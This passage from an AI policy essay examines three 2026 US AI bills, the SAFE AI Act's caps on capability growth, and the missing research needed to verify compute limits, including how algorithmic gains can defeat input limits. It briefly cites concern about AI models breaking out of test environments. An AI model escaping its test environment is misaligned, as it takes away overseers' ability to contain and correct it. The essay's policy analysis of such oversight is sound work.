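But some limits can't be enforced by legislation without research. Congress can ban the release of a model without official approval, and officials can check whether a company has released it. A worldwide ban on secret training runs above a certain size would achieve little without a way to detect them. Nuclear test bans had the same problem, which led to the Vela program for detecting tests. The division of labour between legislators and researchers can explain why most safety grants have nothing to do with limits, but not why so little money goes to verification.

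### Bills that would limit how fast AI improves

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model.

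The third, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, is the most restrictive. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the US institute make them "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The institute could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

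The sponsors justify the bill almost entirely on safety and security grounds. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes her on models that break out of test environments and on threats to public safety and critical infrastructure. Only Don Beyer mentions innovation, at the end of his statement. Critics of economic framing would expect this of a bill with strong limits, but the EU's software law and the UK's law on self-driving vehicles show that economic arguments can support limits too.

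Enforcing the growth limit would require research that hardly anyone has funded. Regulators would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game, and limits on inputs have a loophole. Suppose a rule lets a company double its computing power each year, while better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. Then

growth in effective computing = 2 × 3 = 6.

The company would obey the rule while its effective computing grew sixfold in a year. A regulator could set a tighter limit, but only if it knew how fast algorithms were improving, which companies usually keep secret.

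The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long given how quickly AI is advancing. But 18 months is not long for the research, since it is the maximum length of a single grant under Scaling Trust (ARIA, 2026). The US institute would have to prepare using its appropriation, which was $10 million in fiscal 2026.

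If the bill passes, the institute's purchases would help distinguish between the explanations. A rapid increase in verification research would suggest that governments had neglected it because no law required it. If the institute gained the power to set growth limits and still bought little except tests and security tools, its funding criteria and the companies' influence would be worth examining more closely.
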